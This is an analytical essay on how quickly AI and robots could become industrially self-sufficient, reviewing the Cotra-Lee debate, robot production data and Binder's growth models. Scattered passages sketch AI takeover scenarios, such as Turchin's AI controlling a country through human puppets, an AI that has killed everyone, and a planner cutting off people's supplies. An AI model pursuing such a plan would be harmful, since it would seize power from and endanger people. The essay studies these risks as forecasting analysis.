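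An AI *survives* if it keeps some of its hardware powered for months or years. Dams, solar panels and salvage might be enough. It *maintains* itself if it can replace everything that wears out, which takes working mines, chip plants and transformer factories, or substitutes for all of them. It *expands* if it can also add hardware. Cotra notes that it could fit its first extra copies on the same chips by improving its software. After that it would have to mine more quartz, make more wafers and build more power plants. Growing a thousandfold would be harder, because the AI would run into shortages of materials and pollution from its own factories, and it might have to protect itself against solar storms.

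Getting from surviving to maintaining is much harder than getting from maintaining to expanding. An AI can survive for years without a chip plant, but it needs a source of new chips to maintain itself forever. If its plant makes 1,000 GPUs a year and 900 fail, it is already expanding. How fast it could grow depends on how quickly its factories can build more factories.

Machines can also be very productive without being anywhere near self-sufficient. If every farm worker vanished, combine harvesters would harvest nothing. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector without people. She thinks AI research may be close to that point. Producing AI hardware is further away because it needs so many physical skills, and because someone has to put robots in all the places where people now work. An AI that knew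 how to run a power station still couldn't run it if nobody had installed robots there.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Chip-making leaves almost no room for error, unlike most industrial work. A robot's gears need to be accurate to within micrometres and can be made without a clean room. The features on an advanced chip are measured in nanometres, which are a thousand times smaller. Each wafer also goes through hundreds of steps, and an error in one can ruin the chips, so a plant that gets 99% of its steps right produces scrap.

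Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that chip-making is so profitable that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that AI may also become good enough at learning to work it out again from textbooks and trial and error. These replies are strongest if people are still around while AI learns. An AI that had killed everyone could no longer ask technicians, and it would have to use its remaining chips and electricity for experiments.

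The AI could choose a simpler way to make chips. Human manufacturers choose whatever makes chips cheaply, even if the machines are extraordinarily hard to build. An electron-beam machine is far easier to build than an extreme ultraviolet one and can draw even finer patterns, but it draws them point by point. The exposure time is the area to expose multiplied by the charge needed per unit of area, divided by the beam current. If a quarter of a 300-millimetre wafer needs exposure at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a 100-nanoampere beam takes about 49 hours to draw one layer. An extreme ultraviolet machine prints more than 100 wafers an hour, so matching it would take around 5,000 electron-beam machines.

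No company would pay for that. But an AI with plenty of time could fill warehouses with such machines, or make do with very few new chips. This would simplify only the lithography. The AI would still need pure silicon, coatings, gases and the plant's other machines.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, guesses that an AI could build a robotic industry in about a year. In his scenario, the AI first takes control of one country through human puppets, then has robots build more robots, including humanoids that operate machinery designed for people. He considers chip plants the main difficulty. He doesn't break his rough estimate of a year down into stages.

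Human industry has rarely moved that fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that just building a robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency. Turchin's AI could work faster than human planners, and it would start with a whole country's factories and workforce. If that country already had advanced chip plants, a year might be enough to automate much of the work in them. If it had to build its first plant and all the machines inside, a year seems far too short.

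### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist by early 2036. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has spent years reporting on robots and has seen them spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University, where Starship's four-mile-an-hour delivery robots were already bringing people lunch. He expected to see them everywhere soon, since they seemed to need no major breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars now work too, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. He thinks that after the first prototype of a robot that could replace a human worker,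 it would take another 10 to 20 years to build the 100 million or a billion he considers necessary.

Cotra replies that thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and that they are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make them useful very quickly. She also expects the AI industry to automate itself aggressively, since chip plants can't keep up with demand and their owners would earn a great deal by expanding faster. An AI company could take over the work of a supplier that was slow to automate. She therefore doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She adds that AI might bypass robots by designing tiny machines based on biology.

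The history of self-driving cars supports both Cotra's view and Lee's. Software held the cars back for years, as Cotra says it is holding robots back now. After the software worked, the cars still took years to spread, as Lee would expect.

Lee's better argument is that companies may automate 95–99% of a job and keep a person for the rest, because it's usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to build a robot that can walk over and fetch them. Their output could grow enormously while they remained just as dependent on people. Those people would also have to be on site. If a mine in Chile needs one technician, that technician has to be in Chile. Lee thinks that even a society in which AI made every important decision, and told people what to do through earpieces, would need tens of millions of human workers, and therefore the farms and houses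 that support them.

### Robots at the end of 2026

Robot makers have been increasing production quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that they made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China alone expects to make more than 100,000. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid, since PrimeBOT's robots are consumer products that start at about $3,000.

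Few of these robots do useful physical work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that companies rent out as performers. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The American manufacturer Agility Robotics earned just $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

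The robots now in use do narrow jobs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where 15 humanoids load and unload parts. They could not hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, which could still mean up to 1,200 failures over the 60,000 parts they have handled. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. According to the article's forecast, humanoids will not be able to weld, paint or assemble wiring for at least another eight years. Repairing power lines or unblocking a pump in a mine is much less predictable than any of these jobs.

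Robots' hands remain a weak point. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week, but their hands broke and their AI could not generalise to new tasks. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise a wide range of tasks, and hopes to deliver the first ones to other companies at the end of 2027. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) adds that Elon Musk also called making the robots last without frequent repairs a major hurdle. That problem would be especially serious for a self-sufficient AI, because its robots would have to repair one another.

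Customers are also cautious. GXO, a large warehouse operator, plans to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Even a sudden improvement in robot software would leave manufacturers short of parts. The tightest limit comes from reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and that a humanoid needs six of them. That is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands would need more, perhaps three times as many or more.

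Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. At 10 million a year, building the 100 million robots at the low end of Lee's range would take a decade. But if an AI could sustain itself with a few million, as Cotra's side of the debate suggests, manufacturers could build enough in a year. These estimates assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help much to build other robots.

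## How fast could automated industry outgrow today's economy?

Once robots can do most of the work of building other robots, industry can grow without waiting for new workers to be born and trained. This could cause an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production accelerates. The explosion would probably begin after AI had taken over much of the world's office work, because companies can copy software in minutes but need months or years to build a factory.

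### AI in charge of human workers

Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this might unfold in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. At first, AI would direct human workers in existing plants. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let the AI follow the job and give live advice. The AI could also use recordings from thousands of workers to improve how a whole factory runs. None of this requires new robots, so it could start as soon as AI can plan and supervise well enough.

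Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold at this stage. Advice from AI might double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these guesses gives 12, which they round down to ten. In their forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they suggest that this could happen within a few years.

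The estimate is probably too high for plants that already exist. Top firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, so the doubling and the tripling overlap. Extra workers also can't raise a copper furnace's output beyond its capacity.

### Robot factories that double every year

Human workers can only become so efficient, and growth beyond that limit would need robots that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

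One calculation starts from the output of American factories. US manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital they own. If they produced only new factories and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Automated plants could run day and night, which should more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour, and better management by AI might raise output further. These changes bring the estimated doubling time down to a year or less.

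Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But manufacturers would soon need new robot factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would do the design and management work that manufacturers now pay people to do.

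Growth could speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. If robots followed the same pattern, three one-year doublings would halve their cost and so double their growth rate. The next three doublings would take eighteen months, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into six years, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but that would take nanotechnology.

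### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaced these rough ratios with a model of the entire US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The model starts from an input–output table, which lists what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the amounts of ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

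The recipe for aluminium doesn't include the smelter, which lasts for decades. Binder therefore added data on how many dollars' worth of buildings, machines and vehicles each industry needs per dollar of annual output. He also added public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private industry needs. As this capital wears out, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, while buildings and other structures lose 2–4%.

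In a closed economy, industry can use its output to make other goods, replace worn-out capital, add to the capital stock, or supply consumers. If robots do all the work and people consume nothing, whatever remains after the first two uses becomes new capital. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which such an economy can keep growing.

An economy with only two industries shows how this works. Machine plants make machines, including robots, and power stations make electricity. Making one unit of machines uses 0.2 units of electricity. Making one unit of machines a year requires 1 unit of installed machines, while generating one unit of electricity a year requires 5. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

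| | Machine plants | Power stations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | 100 machines | 20 electricity | |
| Electricity used | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Machines installed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Machines that wear out each year | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The plants make 100 machines a year, and 20 of those replace worn-out ones. The other 80 add 40% to the stock of 200. If half of them go to machine plants and half to power stations, the two industries stay in balance and the economy can keep growing at that rate. No other mix can sustain faster growth, because too few power stations would leave machine plants idle for lack of electricity, and too many would leave some stations without customers. With continuous compounding, an economy growing at rate *g* doubles in 0.693/*g* years, or about 1.7 years here.

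The growth rate depends on the entire supply chain. If each unit of electricity took 10 installed machines instead of 5, making the same 100 machines a year would require a stock of 300. Thirty of the new machines would replace those that wore out, and the other 70 would add only 23% to the stock, even though the machine plants were as efficient as before.

With about 400 industries, the calculation requires a computer but follows the same logic. Let *x* be the list of outputs and, for each unit of output, let *A* be the inputs used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital required. Steady growth at rate *g* with no consumption means *x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*. If the industries depend on one another, only one value of *g* allows every industry to have a positive output, and that value is the von Neumann growth rate.

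### What Binder found

Binder ran the model at four levels of plant use. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates, for three of them: today's operating hours, round-the-clock staffing with realistic maintenance stops, and a theoretical maximum with no stops. Results for the fourth level, where plants run at full capacity within their existing shifts, fall between the first two columns. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

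| Assumption added | Today's hours | Round the clock | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers replace labour, at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to enter use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that replacing workers would barely slow growth because he expects robots to be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. He also assumes that one server with eight GPUs can do the thinking of about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. He says that even a tenfold increase in these costs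 would make no significant difference. But in his own figures, it raises the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, which matters for predicting when industry will have grown a hundredfold.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials stuck in a half-built factory could have been producing more factories. In the main estimate, Binder assumes that structures wait an average of six months before they become useful, and equipment one month. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Quadrupling that construction time would raise the doubling time only from about 1.05 to 1.4 years, with round-the-clock use and before allowing for mining and energy.

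To account for consumption, Binder uses a standard economic model of how a society should divide its output between the present and the future. In this model, the economy grows at a rate of (*r* − *ρ*)/*θ*, where *r* is the von Neumann growth rate, *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Setting *ρ* to 0.1 and *θ* to 1.5 reproduces his figures. At round-the-clock use, people would reinvest a little over half of what they could, and the economy would double every 2.2 years. This row is more of an illustration than a forecast, because nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy.

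The results aren't specific to the United States. Using less detailed data and assuming free labour, Binder gets doubling times from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable.

The capital data are a bigger worry. Official statistics value an old machine at much less than a new one, though the old one may produce nearly as much. A rapidly growing economy would have mostly new machines, so each unit of output could require more capital than today's figures imply, which would slow growth. On the other hand, part of the measured depreciation reflects machines becoming outdated rather than wearing out, and machines wouldn't become outdated if technology were fixed.

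Binder's figures are another reason to doubt the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. Running every plant nonstop would roughly double the output of existing equipment. The remaining factor of five would have to come from much better use of each machine, or from new machines.

Technology wouldn't stay fixed. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at how much faster industry could grow using existing or past methods. For example, companies could remove factory features that serve only workers' comfort and safety, or bring average plants up to the standard of the best.

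### Why the first doubling is slow

A growth rate of 0.59 a year applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%, and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%. The US also has many hospitals, shops and houses, which are useful to people but can't produce machinery such as excavators.

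To see how much the wrong mix matters, suppose that half of the 200 machines in the two-sector economy are in shoe factories, and ignore the electricity those factories use. With only 50 machines in machine plants and 50 in power stations, the economy makes 50 new machines a year. It needs 20 of them to replace worn-out ones, including those in the shoe factories, because people still want shoes. That leaves 30, so total capital grows at only 15% a year at first. If all further investment goes into machine plants and power stations, the first doubling of total capital takes 3.2 years, the second 2.2 and the third 2.0. As the shoe factories become a smaller part of the economy, the doubling time approaches the original 1.7 years.

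Binder modelled the same transition for the US economy, using 71 industries and a planner who chooses the best investments at every moment. Whatever the final goal, the planner expands machinery and metals first because the other industries need their output to expand. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver will similarly go out of the way to reach a motorway. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start so small.

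Electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly. They already make up a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect, and expanding them takes a lot of capital. If consumption stays at today's level, plants run around the clock and new capital works immediately, utilities take 2.4 years to double. With a half-year delay for new capital and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years. Under the most plausible combinations of delays and saving rates, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. Demolishing old capital for its materials would save a few months at most.

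These estimates assume that full automation works from the first day and that the planner makes no mistakes. Real investors would have to compete for the same machine tools and guess which industries to expand. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Existing industry would therefore become more valuable at the start of an industrial explosion.

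A gradual takeoff could shorten the delay, because companies might already have built more power stations and machinery plants by the time AI could do all the work. After a sudden takeoff, an AI would itself have to change almost the entire mix of industries.

### Starting from a small share of investment

Automated industry could also start small and grow beside the ordinary economy. Suppose that existing output stays at *Y* a year, and that investors put a share *s* of it into a new automated sector. The sector starts with no capital and reinvests everything it produces, so its own capital *K* grows at the von Neumann rate *g*, plus whatever investors add:

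d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

After *t* years, its capital is

*K*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Say that the economy has doubled when the automated sector has as much capital as the ordinary economy, whose capital is worth *k* years of output. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for time gives

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

The United States invests about 13% of its output in physical capital. The table shows how long the first doubling would take if existing capital were worth three years of output.

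| Share of output invested | Years to double, *g* = 0.6 | Years to double, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1.3% | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.13% | 12.1 | 21.8 |

Cutting outside investment to a tenth delays the doubling by about four years at the higher growth rate, whether the cut is from 13% to 1.3% or from 1.3% to 0.13%. The date depends on the logarithm of the share invested, so the share has a limited effect on the date, and it has no effect on how fast the sector eventually grows. Halving the growth rate delays the doubling much more when the initial investment is small.

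The formula treats all capital as interchangeable and assumes that the new sector can buy anything it can't yet make. A sector that received 0.13% of US output might be too small to support its own chip plant, and would depend on outside suppliers for years.

### Tasks that people still have to do

These calculations assume full automation, which most economists don't expect soon. Binder contrasts his results with Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder says Acemoglu more or less assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for those ten years. He thinks that anyone who predicts slow growth is really predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

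That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks growth would stay slow even if machines did everything. But it leaves open whether machines will do everything, and Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI was 50 years. In the view of Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

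Binder thinks production could still grow rapidly if a few tasks were left unautomated. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. Lee expected companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs, which by the same arithmetic allows 20-fold to 100-fold growth. A 20-fold increase takes a little over four doublings, so at Binder's rates engineers would have about a decade to automate the rest.

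This works only if the newly available workers have the right skills and, as Lee noted, can be on site. If one unautomated task takes five years to learn, it could delay growth for about that long, no matter how many people want to do it.

Growth also depends on which tasks still need people. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. Babysitting is supplementary by this definition, because an economy can build ever more power stations even if parents always prefer human babysitters. Inspecting transformers would be a bottleneck if only people could do it, because every new power station would need transformers.

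Another objection is that good ideas are getting harder to find. In their review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu stress that AI workers, unlike people, can multiply along with machines. Doubling both would double output, and new technology would raise it further, so growth could keep accelerating. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that standard growth models often assume constant research productivity, when it has been falling sharply. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument allows for some decline, but only if it is slow enough.

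Falling research productivity doesn't affect Binder's growth rates, because his model has no research in it and his economy grows by building more copies of existing machines. It could, however, prevent the acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar expect after the number of robots starts doubling every year.

Besiroglu also debated the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Clancy doubted that growth models could predict anything so far outside experience, because every model leaves things out and an omission that was harmless before might now matter. Besiroglu answered that growth has sped up enormously before, most recently with the industrial revolution. Clancy's worry also applies to Binder, because the recipes in his tables come from an economy that grew by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested whether the machinery industry could become 16 times as large a share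 of output while using the same recipe.

### Ore, oil and chips

Miners usually dig up the best deposits first, so each doubling would take more equipment per tonne of metal. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that marginal grades would fall to about 0.25% by the time the economy was five times its present size, and that mining copper would then take about twice as much capital per tonne. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely slow growth. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate at round-the-clock use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Aluminium, which is far more abundant, could also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

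Oil is a more serious problem. With today's methods, building a capital stock four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Using the equipment prices he expects in 2030, Binder estimates that an economy powered entirely by solar panels and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year and a nuclear-powered one at 0.50. At those rates, the economy would double every 1.4 to 1.5 years, before accounting for construction delays and consumption.

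The solar estimate assumes only four hours of battery storage. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. A fully solar economy would therefore grow more slowly than his figure suggests, unless it ran factories mainly during the day or kept some other source of power. More storage raises the capital needed per unit of electricity, which, as in the two-sector example, slows the growth of everything that uses electricity.

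A commenter in the same discussion suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip-making requires only a small share of the economy's capital, and that the industry can make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once. He admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a broader category in his data might hide a shortage. The commenter wasn't convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly.

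Binder's reply is stronger for the long run than for the first few years. His model gives most equipment an average delay of one month, far less than the wait for one of ASML's lithography machines. Older kinds of chips would be easier to make in bulk, although AI might then need many more of them. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if AI also needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumes.

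### Governments and investors

Governments could slow the explosion by making permits hard to get, or stop it by banning automated factories. Even if delays stretched construction projects to four years, the doubling time would stay well under two years. A worldwide ban would work, but Binder doubts that governments could keep one in place. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in neighboring states. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the technology.

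Competition between governments is a good reason to doubt that they would all hold back. But a country that permits an automated economy still needs advanced chips and the equipment to make them. As long as these come from only a few countries, a small group of governments could delay everyone else by controlling exports. Their power would shrink as other countries learned to make their own.

Investors might also lose confidence. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, installing AI capital shifts income towards people who save more, and their savings make further investment cheaper. The model's economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and excessive optimism can move it from the low level to the high one. If investors realise too early that they have been too optimistic, the transition fails, even though the technology is real. If they realise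 it later, share prices fall but the economy keeps its new capital.

If a sector reinvested everything it earned, a shortage of outside money would hold it back only at the start. A bigger danger to growth is that the owners might spend their profits instead. If they reinvested only half, the sector would grow about half as fast, and any later expansion would take roughly twice as long.

People might have good reason to spend instead of expanding industry, or to stop building. Companies today make things because somebody will eventually want them, so if people remain in control, growth should slow once they have enough. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Others replied that governments might build weapons to keep up with rivals, and that people who want to remake the world can always use more factories. The reader answered that these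 are rather specific scenarios, not a continuation of ordinary economics.

Human wants could sustain several doublings of physical output. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. After that, rapid growth would depend much more on competition for power, or on AI systems with goals of their own.

### What today's industry is worth to an automated one

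The seeded-sector formula also gives a rough estimate of how much time an industrial head start saves. If automated industry grows at 0.6 a year, starting with ten times as much of it saves ln(10)/0.6, or about 3.8 years. An AI with access to all the world's factories would be that far ahead of one with access to a tenth of them, but both would eventually grow at the same rate, which depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. The mines, power stations and machine shops that people have built affect where an industrial explosion starts and how its first years go.

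By the same calculation, an automated economy that lost nine-tenths of its capital in a war would recover in about four years if it still had some of everything it needed. Losing every chip plant could delay recovery far longer than losing most of its factories, because the rest of its industry couldn't keep growing for long without a chip plant.

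## In a gradual takeoff, would existing infrastructure be kept, converted or scrapped?

AI companies need electricity sooner than anyone can build new power stations, so they have started paying to reopen closed ones. The last working reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation, agreed to restart the 835-megawatt reactor and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa that had closed in 2020.

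Some coal plants have also stayed open past their planned closing dates. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the 1,420-megawatt J. H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before it was due to shut. The department feared power shortages across the Midwest, and data centres were only part of the reason for the order.

Developers have converted industrial sites too, though they don't always keep much of what stood there. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put a large data centre into a former Electrolux oven factory in Memphis and had it running in about four months. The building was ready, but the local grid couldn't supply enough power, so xAI installed gas turbines outside. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, a coal plant of about 1.9 gigawatts closed in 2023. Its owners dismantled it, blowing up the chimneys in 2025, but kept its substations and transmission lines for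 a gas plant of up to 4.5 gigawatts that they planned to build on the site to supply data centres.

### The queue for the Texas grid

A grid connection is worth keeping because so many companies are waiting for one. By late July 2026, large electricity users had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects were in the queue and that the state's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts. Developers often apply for several sites and build on only one, so many of these projects will never be built. But adding even a fifth of the requested power would roughly double the state's peak demand.

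On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections until regulators had audited the projects. Texas officials knew little about the projects. The utility commission had asked 377 data-centre firms about their use of water and power, and only 28 had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. This time the grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to 247 projects that wanted at least 75 megawatts and 214 that wanted between 25 and 75.

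The threat of losing a connection worked better, and 93% of projects had answered by early November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott had also told environmental regulators in September to stop approving data-centre permits. They resumed in November, although ERCOT wasn't due to report its findings until 10 December. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep projects paused until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Before she took office, the regulators issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

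The pause on connections never applied to projects that bring their own power. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes on-site gas generators as the remaining workaround and notes that New York had begun its own year-long halt in July. Restrictions like these make sites that already have a connection more valuable, which helps old power stations and factories survive. They also encourage AI companies to build private power supplies, and companies that do so have less reason to care whether the public grid is in good repair.

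### What demolition would gain

Developers want old sites because new ones take too long. If robots could do all the work, a planner might instead tear down old buildings and machines to make factories from the pieces, but this saved little time in Binder's model of how the US economy would shift towards heavy industry. He let the planner demolish any of the country's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets and recover a fraction of the construction work, machinery and electronics they contain. Each recovered unit counted as one that builders or machine makers no longer had to supply. Even when he set the fraction unrealistically high, the growth of electricity and other utilities came at most a few months sooner.

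Binder gives two reasons. Most existing capital is used to make things people consume, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards, which the model rules out. And most of the surplus capital in a fast-growing economy is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

The result therefore applies to an economy that still provides for everyone at today's level. If it stopped doing so, the planner could strip hospitals and shoe factories, because serving consumers would no longer protect them. The point about housing would still hold, because a bungalow contains few parts that a steelworks needs.

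The economy in the earlier example had 100 machines in machine plants and power stations and another 100 in shoe factories. As long as people get their shoes, demolishing the shoe factories gains nothing. If people no longer get shoes and half of the shoe machines can be reused, the growing part of the economy goes from 100 machines to 150. At a growth rate of 40% a year, that saves ln(1.5)/0.4, or about one year, of growth. If the other 100 units of capital had been houses, the planner would have gained almost nothing in either case.

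A planner who didn't care about people would probably gain more by cutting off their supplies than by salvaging their buildings. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Much of that is services, but it also includes electricity, fuel and transport, which the planner could redirect to factories, leaving houses standing but without power.

Binder's capital data include buildings and machines but not land, so his test can't show whether a suburb would be worth clearing for its land.

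### The yearly cost of keeping a building

Owners would decide these things one asset at a time. Suppose that an owner could sell the site and materials of an old building for *S*, after paying for demolition, and that new capital grows at a rate *g*. If the owner sells now and reinvests, the money grows to about (1 + *g*)*S* in a year. If the owner keeps the building, it earns *R* over the year, after running costs and repairs, and the site and materials are still worth *S*. Keeping it is better when

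*R* + *S* > (1 + *g*)*S*, which simplifies to *R* > *gS*

Holding the asset therefore costs *gS* a year, and the owner should sell once *g* exceeds *R*/*S*. The building's original cost doesn't affect the decision, because that money is gone whether the owner sells or not.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. A growth rate of 0.05 is close to an ordinary return on investment today, and 0.6 is about what Binder found for an automated economy that runs its plants around the clock.

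| | Power plant | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings after costs, *R* | $160 million | $5 million |
| Value of site and materials, *S* | $200 million | $20 million |
| Yearly cost of holding it, *g* = 0.05 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of holding it, *g* = 0.6 | $120 million | $12 million |
| Growth rate at which selling becomes better | 0.8 | 0.25 |

At today's returns, the owners of the power plant and the warehouse both keep them. At 0.6, the power plant still earns more than it costs to hold, but keeping the warehouse loses $7 million a year, so its owner sells.

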